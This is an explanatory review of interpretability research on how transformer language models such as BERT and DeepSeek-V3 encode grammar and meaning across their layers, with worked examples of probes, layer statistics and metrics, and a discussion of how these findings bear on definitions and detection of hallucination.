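# Where transformer language models hold grammar and meaning across their layers, and what this has to do with hallucination

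## What do layers, probes, syntax, meaning and hallucination refer to here?

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Given the words "Rome is the capital of", it computes how likely each possible next word is. A chatbot writes by choosing one of the likely words, adding it to the text and running the model again. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A transformer processes text in a series of steps called layers. The layers share the same structure but have different learned numbers. BERT, a much-studied model that Google released in 2018, has 12 or 24 layers, depending on the version. The smallest of Meta's first Llama models has 32.

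Researchers who study the internals of transformer language models try to find out which layers hold which kinds of information. The best-known answer is that earlier layers hold grammar and later layers hold meaning. Some have linked this ordering to hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce fluent statements that are false or that their source does not support. Whether the link holds depends a good deal on how one defines "meaning" and "hallucination", and the literature uses both words in several incompatible ways.

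### One sentence through the stack

The model first splits the text into tokens, which can be words, parts of words or single letters (Preiß, 2025, *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs*). Suppose "Rome is the capital of" becomes five tokens, one per word. A learned table turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers called its embedding. The original transformer also added a code for each token's position, since the word order would otherwise be lost. The layers then update each token's vector in turn, and the vector after a given layer is the token's hidden state at that layer.

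Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. Attention moves information between tokens, and it does so through several units, or heads, that work in parallel. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the computation. For the token "of", a head computes a query vector *q* from the hidden state of "of", and a key vector *k* from the hidden state of every token up to that point. It then compares them:

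$$a_j = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here *d* is the number of entries in each of the two vectors, and the softmax function turns any list of scores into positive shares that add up to 1. If "capital" gets a share of 0.6 and "Rome" 0.3, the head's output for "of" is mostly a blend of vectors computed from those two tokens. The feed-forward part then takes each token's vector separately, multiplies it by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), feed-forward parts contain about two-thirds of a model's learned numbers.

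Neither part replaces the running vector. Both add to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update of layer ℓ as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where MLP is the feed-forward part and the formula leaves out some rescaling. The hidden state after layer 20 is therefore the embedding plus forty updates, two from each layer. Whatever layer 3 wrote can still be there at layer 20, unless a later update has cancelled it. So a researcher who finds a property in the hidden states after layer 20 has not thereby shown that layer 20 computed it. And because models differ in their number of layers, comparisons between them usually go by relative depth: layer 16 of 32 and layer 12 of 24 are both at 50%.

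After the last layer, *L*, the model turns the hidden state of the final token into probabilities. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the step as

$$p(\text{next token}) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_L))$$

LN is a rescaling, and the matrix *W<sub>U</sub>* has one row for each token in the vocabulary, so multiplying by it gives one score per token. Softmax then raises *e* to each score and divides each result by their sum. In a vocabulary of only three tokens, scores of 4 for "Italy", 2 for "France" and 1 for "the" would become about 84%, 11% and 4%.

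The same matrix can also multiply a hidden state from a middle layer, since all hidden states have the same length. This is called early exit, or the logit lens, and it approximates what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. According to *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), it works without special training because each layer only adds to the vector, so hidden states change gradually. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a twelve-layer model processes the sequence A B C A B. The expected next token, C, might enter the twenty most likely candidates at layer 6 but reach first place only at the end. The main reason for caution, they note, is that the matrix belongs to the last layer, and a middle layer may hold the same information in a format that the matrix does not fit. A poor early-exit prediction is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent.

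All of this describes a decoder-only model, such as Llama or DeepSeek-V3, which processes text from left to right. BERT is an encoder model, trained to fill in masked words in a sentence, such as "Rome is the ___ of Italy", using the text on both sides. The difference matters for any statement about layers, because in BERT the hidden state of "Rome" can contain information about "Italy" from the first layer on, while in Llama it can't at any layer, since "Italy" comes later. In Llama, only the last token's hidden state can draw on the whole sentence. Few studies compare the two designs directly. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformers and found that 59% examined only models that work in both directions, 28% only left-to-right models, and 13% both.

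### How a probe reads a hidden state

Early exit yields only tokens from the vocabulary. To find out whether a hidden state contains something else, such as the word class of a token, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes the hidden state as its input. The simplest kind is linear:

$$p = \mathrm{sigmoid}(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \mathrm{sigmoid}(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

To train a probe for nouns, a researcher runs many sentences through the model, saves each token's hidden state *h* after layer 8, and labels each token as noun or not. Training adjusts the weights *w* and the number *b* until *p* is near 1 for nouns and near 0 for other tokens. If the hidden state had only two numbers, then *h* = (2, −1), *w* = (1.5, 0.5) and *b* = −0.5 would give a sum of 2 and a *p* of 0.88.

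The model stays frozen, meaning that its weights do not change. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) froze BERT in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* because training could otherwise rearrange the hidden states to suit the probe, and the result would no longer describe the original model. The researcher then repeats the procedure at every layer and compares the scores. If the probe does well on new sentences, the property is decodable at that layer, whether or not the model uses it.

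"Does well" can refer to several scores. For example, a model gives ten answers, three of them false, and a probe rates how likely each answer is to be false. It rates the false answers 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, one true answer 0.7, and the other six below 0.4. With a cut-off at 0.5, the probe flags three answers, two of which are false.

- Accuracy is the share of correct verdicts, here 8 of 10. That sounds better than it is, since a probe that never flags anything would reach 7 of 10.
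- F1 combines precision (two of the three flagged answers are false) with recall (the probe flags two of the three false answers). It is the harmonic mean of the two, here 0.67. The probe that never flags anything gets 0.
- AUROC needs no cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen false answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen true one. There are 21 such pairs, and the false answer wins 19 of them, so the AUROC is 0.90. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

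Tenney and colleagues scored their probes for grammar and meaning by F1. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, scored their detection of wrong answers by AUROC. An F1 of 0.8 is not comparable with an AUROC of 0.8, which makes it harder to tell whether the layers that are good for meaning are also good for truth.

### Syntax, two kinds of meaning, and truth

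Three short strings are enough to separate four properties.

| | Grammatical | Words have a sense | Says something | True |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome is the capital of Italy | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Rome is the capital of France | yes | yes | yes | no |
| capital Italy the is of Rome | no | yes | no | neither |

Syntax is grammatical structure: the class of each word, how words group into phrases, and which word depends on which. The sentences about Italy and France have the same syntax. A common test uses pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail. Graichen and colleagues cite "Many girls insulted themselves" and the same sentence with "herself". A model that handles agreement correctly should give "themselves" the higher probability. Researchers differ on where syntax ends and meaning begins. Graichen and colleagues' review places coreference, or which expressions refer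 to the same person or thing, among the syntactic phenomena, though close to meaning, while Tenney and colleagues count it as high-level semantic information. The same result can therefore be reported as being about syntax or about meaning, depending on how a study labels the task.

Lexical meaning is the sense of a single word in its context. "Capital" can mean a seat of government, a sum of money or an upper-case letter. Barez and colleagues use the example of "bank", which can mean a financial institution or the edge of a river. A word's sense partly survives when the sentence's words are scrambled. With "Rome" and "Italy" nearby, a reader still takes "capital" to mean a city, so a probe could identify the sense without access to the meaning of the whole sentence.

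Sentence meaning is what the whole sentence says. "Italy's capital is Rome" and "Roma è la capitale d'Italia" have the same meaning, though they differ in wording and language. Farquhar and colleagues treat two answers as having the same meaning if each entails the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer to a question about France. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) instead averages the vectors of sentences that share a structure, and separately those of sentences that share content, and treats each average as an estimate of what the group has in common.

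Factual truth is a relation between what a sentence says and the world. "Florence is the capital of Italy" was true from 1865 to 1871 and is false now, though readers understand it the same way. The sentence about France is false, but it must still have a clear meaning for anyone to tell that it is false. A layer that holds meaning therefore need not hold truth. Its hidden states might represent precisely which city is said to be the capital of which country, equally well for Italy and France, and contain nothing that marks the statement about France as false.

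### Kinds of hallucination

Like the sentence about France and unlike the scrambled string, hallucinations are typically grammatical and make a definite claim, which is why readers believe them. In the broad sense, a hallucination is fluent output that is false or that lacks support in the source the model was given. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes factuality hallucinations, where the output conflicts with knowledge about the world, from faithfulness hallucinations, where it departs from the input.

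*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples in which the standards for judging an answer conflict. In the first, a user supplies a document stating that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars and asks where they took place according to the document. A model that answers "Paris" is right about the world but unfaithful to the source. In the reverse case, a model with training data up to September 2023 names Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Games. That was false by late 2024, but *HalluLens* does not call it a hallucination because the answer agrees with everything the model had access to. It is a hallucination under the broad definition, so a detector's score can change depending on which definition the test set follows.

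The older terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" don't help here, because papers define "extrinsic" differently. In *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), an extrinsic hallucination adds content that the source can neither confirm nor refute. For Bang and colleagues, it is content inconsistent with the training data. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) uses the word for cases where a model fails to retrieve a fact that its training text covered. It also objects that the split between factuality and faithfulness confuses the cause of an error with the way one tests for it. That objection is fair with respect to causes, but most detectors are trained on answers that someone has marked as right or wrong, so what counts as an error for them depends on the test.

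A model can hallucinate because it lacks a fact or because it has the fact but fails to produce it. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) separates these cases by asking the same question six times. It treats the fact as missing if the correct answer never appears and as known if it appears all six times, and it leaves out the cases in between. For known facts, it then changes the surrounding prompt to see whether the model still answers correctly. Asked for the national animal of Greenland, Llama-3.1-8B gave the expected answer, the polar bear, but after an added instruction to be factual and precise, it answered "Arctic fox". Looking the fact up would help a model that lacks it, but this model already had it available.

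In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction under different names. A confabulation is an answer that stays wrong under every rewording, instruction and sampling setting they try. A semantic illusion is a wrong answer that some such change corrects. The term "semantic illusion" comes from a psychology puzzle in which people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark tend to say two, although they know it was Noah. If the model never gets the answer right but signals doubt under some condition, Kim and colleagues count the answer as neither, because they define a hallucination as confidently wrong. They call the label "confabulation" provisional, because another rewording might still produce the correct answer.

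Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" to mean nearly the opposite of what Kim and colleagues mean by it: a wrong answer that is also arbitrary, changing with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. Kim and colleagues would call the wrong answer a semantic illusion, because another run recovers the correct one. Yarin Gal co-wrote both papers, so the conflicting definitions hardly come from rival research groups.

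### From the order of layers to the truth of answers

The first claim is that transformers hold syntax in earlier layers and meaning in later ones. Its usual source is the BERT study by Tenney and colleagues. The second claim is that this order is relevant to whether a model's output is true. Chuang and colleagues note that transformers "have been loosely shown" to hold lower-level information, such as word classes, in earlier layers and more semantic information in later ones. They add evidence that facts are held in particular layers, and propose to reduce hallucination by contrasting the predictions of late layers with those of early ones. Preiß starts from reports that the middle to later layers are the most informative about hallucination, and builds a detector that learns how much weight to give each layer.

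The claim about truth does not follow from the claim about the order of grammar and meaning across layers. "Semantic" in the BERT work refers to matters such as who did what to whom, and a sentence can make these clear and still be false, for example by saying that Rome is in France. Later layers might carry both meaning and signs of truth, the two might peak at different depths, or a detector might pick up something else that correlates with false answers. Distinguishing these possibilities requires measuring meaning and truth separately, preferably in the same layers of the same model.

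## What did the first layer-by-layer studies of BERT find?

The idea that lower layers hold grammar and higher layers hold meaning is a little older than the research on BERT. In 2018, Matthew Peters and colleagues studied earlier networks trained to predict words and found local syntax in the lower layers and coreference in the upper ones. *Understanding Representations from Pre-trained Language Models* (Vu, 2019) taught students the general rule that the lowest layers hold local syntax and higher layers hold more semantic content. By then, the study of BERT by Tenney and colleagues was a more famous source for the rule.

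Its title refers to a "classical NLP (natural language processing) pipeline". Before neural networks became standard, engineers often built language software as a series of separate programs. The first program labelled each word with its part of speech and passed the result to a parser, which worked out the grammatical structure. Later programs found the names of people and places, then who did what to whom, and finally which expressions referred to the same thing. BERT's designers did not build these steps into it. On a poster about the study, Tenney and colleagues asked whether BERT learns linguistic abstractions at all or is "just really good at summarizing co-occurrence statistics". Finding the same steps in BERT's layers, in the same order, would be evidence that it learns abstractions.

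### Eight tasks on a frozen model

Tenney and colleagues froze both sizes of BERT, BERT-base (12 layers) and BERT-large (24 layers), and trained probes for eight tasks. All eight use a format called edge probing, in which each example marks one or two stretches of a sentence, called spans, and the probe has to label the span or the relation between the two. The invented sentence "Anna sent the parcel to Rome because she had sold it" can illustrate all eight tasks.

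| Task | Marked span or spans | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (word class) | parcel | noun |
| Constituents (phrases) | the parcel | noun phrase |
| Dependencies | sent, parcel | object |
| Entities | Rome | place |
| Semantic roles | sent, the parcel | thing sent |
| Coreference | Anna, she | same person |
| Semantic proto-roles | sent, Anna | acted on purpose |
| Relations | parcel, Rome | thing and destination |

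The probe receives only the hidden states of the tokens inside the marked spans. In the coreference example, it gets vectors for "Anna" and "she" but not for "sold" or "because". If the probe does better with BERT's hidden states than with the bare embeddings of the same words, the layers must have added information from the rest of the sentence to those vectors.

### Two ways of giving a task a depth

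To find where a task belongs, Tenney and colleagues used two statistics that combine layers. A separate score for each layer would not quite show this, since the information might be spread over several layers, or a later layer might discard it.

For the first, the probe reads a weighted average of all the layers, counting the embeddings as layer 0. Up to a scaling factor, its input for a token is

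$$h = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s^{(\ell)}\, h^{(\ell)}, \qquad s = \mathrm{softmax}(a)$$

Training adjusts the numbers *a* together with the rest of the probe, separately for each task. Tenney and colleagues take a large weight *s* as evidence that a layer holds much of the information for the task, and they summarise the weights by their centre of gravity:

$$E_s[\ell] = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \ell \cdot s^{(\ell)}$$

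The second statistic comes from a series of probes. The first probe, *P*<sup>(0)</sup>, has only the embeddings, *P*<sup>(1)</sup> has layers 0 and 1, and so on up to a probe with every layer. The differential score Δ is the gain in F1 from one extra layer, and the expected layer is the average position of those gains:

$$\Delta^{(\ell)} = F_1\big(P^{(\ell)}\big) - F_1\big(P^{(\ell-1)}\big), \qquad E_\Delta[\ell] = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell \cdot \Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta^{(\ell)}}$$

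Roughly, this is the layer at which the probe first gets an example right, among the examples that need some layer to get right.

Here are invented figures for a model with four layers and two tasks.

| | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word class: weight *s* | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Word class: F1 with layers up to this one | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
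| Coreference: weight *s* | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Coreference: F1 with layers up to this one | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

For word class, the centre of gravity is 1 × 0.40 + 2 × 0.30 + 3 × 0.15 + 4 × 0.05 = 1.65. The gains in F1 at layers 1 to 4 are 0.06, 0.02, 0.01 and 0, which total 0.09, so the expected layer is (0.06 + 0.04 + 0.03) / 0.09, or about 1.4. For coreference, the same calculations give a centre of gravity of 2.8 and an expected layer of 2.4, so both statistics place word class at an earlier layer than coreference.

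The numbers in this example can be misread in two ways. The expected layer leaves out whatever the probe gets right from the embeddings alone, so the 1.4 for word class describes only the last 9 points of F1, not the first 88. The centre of gravity is an average, so one task can have a higher centre than another even if upper layers matter no more to it than lower ones. A third task with a weight of 0.2 on every layer, for example, would have its centre at 2.0, above word class.

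### What the averages showed and what they hid

In BERT-large, both statistics rose from parts of speech through constituents, dependencies and semantic roles to coreference. BERT-base gave the same general order, with each task at about the same relative depth. Later papers usually cite this result in a sentence, and most of those sentences state it less carefully than the original paper does.

The two statistics gave the same order but different depths. For many tasks, most of the gain in F1 came in layers 1 to 7 of 24, so the probes could label most examples before 30% relative depth. The mixing weights were concentrated much later, in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to shallow statistical patterns, which are enough to guess many examples, so that only the hard ones need the later layers. The extreme case was parts of speech, where the probe had 89% of the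 tags right at layer 0, before any attention had moved information between words. A probe needs no context to label a word like "parcel", which is nearly always a noun.

The slogan "syntax low, semantics high" is least accurate about semantics. Tenney and colleagues measured how concentrated each task was in particular layers by calculating the Kullback–Leibler divergence of its weights and gains from an even spread. The divergence is zero for an even spread and largest when a single layer has everything. Syntactic tasks scored high. For relations and proto-roles, the weights were close to even, and F1 kept improving a little through nearly all the layers. An even spread over layers 0 to 24 has its centre of gravity at 12, so a semantic task can come out "later" than a syntactic one without being especially tied to the later layers. The finding is closer to "syntax in a few layers, semantics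 in nearly all of them". Tenney and colleagues left open whether BERT represents these semantic properties poorly or they are inherently harder to localise.

Single sentences could also depart from the average order, in which entities come before semantic roles. One example is "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits", where "smoked" means "beat" and Toronto is a team. At first the entity probe's top label for "toronto" was a place. According to Tenney and colleagues' poster, the probe for semantic roles had settled by layer 2 or 3 on "toronto" as the thing being smoked, and the entity label then changed from place to organisation over layers 3 to 7.

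The other example begins "china today blacked out a cnn interview", where "china today" is the name of a broadcaster. The early labels treated "today" as an ordinary noun and a date. The word class changed to proper noun in layers 3 to 5 and the entity type to organisation in layers 4 to 5. From layers 6 to 9, the role probe began to favour "china today" as the one doing the blacking out. These changes follow the textbook order, but they also replaced earlier labels that were wrong. The old software could not do this if each program only passed its result forward.

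Tenney and colleagues conclude that BERT revises low-level decisions using higher-level information. Their evidence is consistent with this, but it shows only the order in which labels changed, in sentences chosen for their ambiguity. A role label could settle before an entity label changes without causing that change. Showing causation would require interfering with the role information and checking whether "toronto" stayed labeled as a city.

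### Sentences, phrases and trees

The eight tasks concern words and pairs of spans. Also in 2019, Ganesh Jawahar, Benoît Sagot and Djamé Seddah probed BERT-base with tasks about whole sentences and found three bands instead of a long sequence. Surface features, such as the number of words in a sentence, were easiest to decode from the lower layers. Syntactic features, such as the depth of the sentence's grammatical tree, were easiest to decode from the middle layers, and semantic features from the upper layers.

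Their semantic group included the tense of the main verb and whether its subject was singular or plural, which many linguists would call grammar. The result for the upper layers is therefore weak evidence about sentence meaning and no evidence about truth.

By one measure in the same paper, phrase type, a syntactic property, was most visible in the lowest layer, which fits badly with the finding that syntax is held in the middle layers. Jawahar and his co-authors grouped phrase vectors into clusters, without training a probe, and checked how well the clusters matched types such as noun phrase and verb phrase. They scored the match by normalised mutual information, which is 0 for clusters unrelated to the types and 1 for a perfect match. The score was 0.38 at layer 1, fell to 0.16 by layer 8 and was 0.19 at layer 12.

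John Hewitt and Christopher Manning's structural probe, from the same year, put another piece of syntax much higher. Instead of labelling spans, it tries to recover the whole dependency tree of a sentence, in which each word except the root hangs from another word. The distance between two words in the tree is the number of links on the path between them. In "dogs chase cats", both nouns hang from the verb, so "dogs" and "chase" are one link apart and "dogs" and "cats" two. The probe learns a matrix *B* such that, after multiplication by *B*, the squared distance between two hidden states approximates the distance in the tree:

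$$d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 = \lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert^2 \approx d_{\mathrm{tree}}(i, j)$$

Squaring the distances makes it possible to match trees that ordinary distances can't. If "chase" is at (0, 0), "dogs" at (1, 0) and "cats" at (0, 1), the squared distance is 1 from the verb to each noun and 2 between the nouns, as in the tree. With ordinary distances, a verb with three dependents would be impossible to place, because each dependent would have to lie directly opposite both of the others.

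A standard algorithm uses the predicted distances between all pairs of words to find the tree that connects the words with the smallest total distance. *Syntax Representation in Word Embeddings and Neural Networks* (Limisiewicz and Mareček, 2020) reports that the best result came from layer 15 of BERT-large, where the probe attached 82.5% of words correctly. This score ignores punctuation and the direction of the links. The first layer of ELMo, an earlier network, reached 77.0%. A companion probe predicts a word's depth in the tree from the squared length of its transformed vector. At layer 16, it identified the root of the sentence in 90.1% of cases.

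Layers 15 and 16 of 24 are at 63% and 67% relative depth, which is not early. One of Vu's slides shows the kind of sentence that makes whole syntax trees hard to recover: "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". The words "the store was out of food" are adjacent and make sense together, but the chef was out of food, not the store. A probe can label "the store" as a noun phrase from two neighbouring words, but to link "chef" with "was" it needs hidden states that reflect the structure of the whole sentence.

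*Derivational Probing* (2025) tested this difference directly by comparing the depth of small structures, such as subject and object phrases, with the depth of the overall structure that joins them. In both BERT-base and BERT-large, the overall structure had the highest expected layer in every set of sentences, and the small structures tended to appear lower. Some syntax is therefore available in BERT's early layers, and some only in the layers that the slogan assigns to meaning.

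### Distance between words, length of vectors, type of probe

If small structures come early and large ones late, the order of the eight tasks might reflect size rather than the difference between grammar and meaning. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021) tested this in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*. They define an example's context length as the distance from the start of its first span to the end of its last. In the sentence about Anna, "sent" and "parcel" are two words apart, and "Anna" and "she" are seven apart. Coreference often links words that are far apart, and it might come out late for that reason alone.

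Slobodkin and colleagues repeated the measurement on BERT-base with seven of the eight tasks, leaving out parts of speech, and confirmed the 2019 findings. They then sorted the examples by context length. As they included longer examples, the expected layer rose for coreference, semantic roles, dependencies and relations. Differences in length could even reverse the order of two tasks. Dependencies had a lower expected layer than entities within every range of lengths, but a higher one when all the dependency examples were at least 9 tokens long and all the entity examples were 3 to 5. For example, if dependencies were resolved at layer 3 when short and layer 5 when long, and entities at layer 4 when short and layer 6 when long, dependencies would be lower at each length, but long dependencies would still be higher than short entities.

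To compare two tasks fairly, they gave both the same mix of lengths. For tasks *t*<sub>1</sub> and *t*<sub>2</sub> and context length *c*, the adjusted difference is

$$\sum_c \big(E_\Delta[\ell \mid c, t_2] - E_\Delta[\ell \mid c, t_1]\big)\, P(c \mid t_1)$$

so that the lengths found in the first task's data decide how much each range counts. The adjustment made one difference between tasks more than 50 times as large. That sounds dramatic mainly because the original difference was almost zero; the change was 1.24 layers. Another difference shrank by 86%, or 0.73 layers. By choosing different lengths for each task, Slobodkin and colleagues could obtain 196 different rankings of the seven tasks.

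Seven tasks can be ranked in 5,040 ways, so context length can't produce just any order. For dependencies and entities, holding context length constant supports the old pipeline, in which parsing comes before recognizing names. But the study does undermine the inference that coreference has a higher expected layer because it is semantic.

The mixing weights have a different weakness, because they also depend on the length, or norm, of each layer's vectors. If one layer's vectors are a tenth as long as the others, that layer needs ten times the weight to contribute as much, and the large weight can be mistaken for a sign of rich information. *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2021) found this problem in XLNet, a relative of BERT that learns to predict tokens in shuffled order and whose embeddings are far shorter than its later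 hidden states. An earlier study had concluded from the mixing weights that XLNet relies heavily on its embeddings for coreference, but the probe may only have been compensating for their short length. The problem is smaller in BERT, whose vectors have similar norms in all layers, although Fayyaz and colleagues warn that even small differences could affect the result.

They used a measure that treats each layer separately. Imagine sending someone the correct labels for 1,000 examples with four possible labels each. Without any help this takes 2 bits per label, or 2,000 bits. If a probe can predict most labels from the hidden states, a shorter message is enough. Should the message take 400 bits, counting the cost of training the probe, the compression is 2,000 / 400 = 5. In general,

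$$c = \frac{N \log_2 K}{\mathrm{MDL}}$$

where *N* is the number of examples, *K* the number of possible labels and MDL the minimum description length, the length of the message in bits. A useless layer gives a compression of 1. Counting the cost of training also guards against a probe that learns the task by itself instead of reading it from the model, a problem that other researchers address with control tasks.

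Fayyaz and colleagues applied this to five tasks in the 12-layer versions of BERT, XLNet and ELECTRA, a model trained to spot words that a second network has replaced. In all three, compression started low, peaked in the middle layers and fell towards the end. The peak came earlier in XLNet than in BERT, and later in ELECTRA, although probes for dependencies reached almost the same F1 in all three models (93.9 for XLNet, 94.2 for BERT and 94.8 for ELECTRA). Fayyaz and colleagues hypothesize that the peaks differ because BERT and XLNet have to turn their last hidden states back into particular words, a surface task that may push out other information, whereas spotting a replaced word depends on context right up to the last layer. If so, the depth at which a property appears partly reflects what the model was trained to output, and BERT's layer numbers may not apply to a model that predicts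 the next token.

The order can also depend on the type of probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) identified the attention heads essential to each task and calculated their centre of gravity across the layers. With a small neural network as the probe, the order from the lowest layers to the highest was parts of speech, constituents, semantic roles, entities and coreference, close to the order found in 2019. With another classifier, constituents, semantic roles and coreference all fell below parts of speech. With a trained prompt instead of a classifier, semantic roles came first and parts of speech last. These results concern attention heads rather than hidden states, so they don't directly contradict the result for BERT, but they suggest that the order is not a property of the model alone.

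### What is left of the pipeline

Jingcheng Niu, Wenjie Lu and Gerald Penn made the most direct challenge in 2022, when they re-examined the studies by Tenney and colleagues and by Jawahar and colleagues. Those studies had used probes to find which layer matters. Niu, Lu and Penn's probe, GridLoc, weights a sentence's hidden states by both layer and token position. They also compared the weights across rounds of training and across random seeds, the arbitrary starting numbers of a training run, because a pattern that belongs to BERT should not depend much on either.

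They found no conclusive support for a pipeline of separate layers for surface features, syntax and semantics. They did find other regularities that were stronger than those tied to depth, and concluded that BERT's internal organisation has a linguistic basis that layers alone explain poorly. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) infers from this that the reported layer effects may be artefacts of token position and training dynamics. This is only a possibility, since a lack of conclusive support for an order is not evidence that the order is absent.

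The 2019 result still holds on average. With the original data, probes on BERT need fewer layers for parts of speech and phrases than for coreference, and Slobodkin and colleagues reproduced the expected layers behind most of that ranking. *Derivational Probing* adds good evidence that BERT's hidden states reflect small phrases before the structure of a whole sentence. There is much less evidence for a pipeline in which BERT finishes processing grammar before it processes meaning. Even in the 2019 results, the semantic tasks were spread over nearly all layers, and some of their apparent depth may come from the distance between the words involved.

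## Does the order hold in today's language models?

BERT differs from a current chatbot in its size and training, and in using the text on both sides of a word. A review of 337 articles by Graichen and colleagues gives a first idea of whether the order holds beyond the early studies. Of the probing studies they covered, 56 report where in the model syntax was easiest to decode, most often in the middle layers. That agrees with the BERT results for whole syntax trees, which peaked at about two-thirds of the model's depth, but not with the slogan that grammar comes first. The studies usually describe syntax as stronger in the middle layers, without claiming that it is absent elsewhere. Graichen and colleagues warn that the line between "middle" and "upper" layers is somewhat subjective, so one study's upper layer may be another's middle layer.

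The review provides little evidence about recent models, because 58% of its roughly 3,000 results concern BERT and its variants. Probing also requires access to hidden states, so researchers outside AI companies can only probe models with public weights. The newest models in the studies below date from 2025, and most of them are small by current standards.

### Matched sentences in DeepSeek-V3

One exception is DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion learned numbers, about 2,000 times as many as BERT-large. Santiago Acevedo, Alessandro Laio and Marco Baroni studied it in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026). They compared pairs of sentences that share either their grammar or their meaning, instead of training a probe for each property.

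For grammar, they used pairs such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". Both sentences follow the same template of word classes (determiner, adjective, noun, verb, preposition, determiner, noun), but their meanings are unrelated. The second sentence is the first one's "syntax twin". Gemini and ChatGPT generated about 2,000 such pairs. For meaning, ChatGPT paraphrased each original sentence, turning "We must carefully observe the rules" into "The rules must be followed with care".

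A sentence has one hidden state per token, but the comparison needs one vector per sentence. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni tried concatenating the vectors of the last few tokens (six for the twins, three for the paraphrases), which preserves the token order. They also tried averaging the vectors, which discards it.

They then asked whether the original sentences and their twins form the same neighbourhoods. Suppose the original sentence closest to the one about the traveler is a sentence about a sailor. If the layer reflects syntax, the sailor sentence's twin should also be close to the sentence about the fox. It might be the fox sentence's nearest neighbour, or its 900th nearest. The similarity score averages these ranks over all sentences and in both directions:

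$$\text{Similarity} = 1 - \frac{1}{N^2}\left(\sum_{i,j:\,r^A_{ij}=1} r^B_{ij} + \sum_{i,j:\,r^B_{ij}=1} r^A_{ij}\right)$$

Here *N* is the number of sentences in each set, and *r*<sup>A</sup><sub>ij</sub> is the rank of sentence *i* among the neighbours of sentence *j* in set A. With 2,000 pairs, every rank is 1 and the score is 0.999 when the two sets agree perfectly. When the sets are unrelated, the average rank is about 1,000 and the score is about 0. A score of 0.7 corresponds to an average rank of 300.

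The syntax twins scored above 0.7 at every layer with concatenated tokens, and above 0.4 at every layer with averaged ones. The paraphrases scored low in the early layers and high in the central ones, and their scores dropped clearly only at the last layer. Averaging raised the paraphrases' scores, presumably because they put their words in a different order. So in DeepSeek-V3 the old rule holds up fairly well for sentence meaning, which becomes prominent later, but not for syntax, which is present at every layer and not just the early ones.

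Correct word classes in the right order might be enough to produce the high early score for syntax, even if nothing in the vectors indicates which word depends on which. Concatenation matches words by position, counting back from the last word, and a probe on BERT could already identify the class of most words from their embeddings.

Word classes are also an imperfect stand-in for structure. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni point out that one template can cover two structures. In "I ate the mango with a spoon", the last three words go with "ate". "I liked the twist in the plot" has the same template, but its last three words go with "twist". They checked samples of every template and found that each one tended to represent a single structure. That makes the templates reasonable labels for structures, but it doesn't show that the model's early layers represent more than the templates. Their sentences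 also have at most ten words, so they can contain little of the long-distance structure that appeared in BERT's later layers.

### Subtracting grammar or meaning

In the same study, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni tried to remove each kind of information from the sentence vectors. Averaging the vectors of many sentences that share a template but differ in meaning should keep the template and blur the rest. They call this average the syntax centroid, *S*. For the semantic centroid, *T*, they averaged the vectors of one sentence's translations into Arabic, Chinese, German, Italian, Spanish and Turkish, which share its content but not its words or word order. They left the original sentence out of both averages, and its paraphrase out of the semantic one.

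To remove syntax from a sentence vector *X*, they subtracted its projection onto the centroid, the part of *X* that points in the same direction as *S*:

$$X \perp S = X - \frac{X \cdot S}{|S|^2}\,S$$

If *X* = (3, 1) and *S* = (1, 1), then *X* · *S* is 4 and |*S*|² is 2, so the formula subtracts (2, 2) and leaves (1, −1). The dot product of this remainder with *S* is zero, so it has no component in the direction of the centroid. The procedure for meaning is the same, with *T* in place of *S*.

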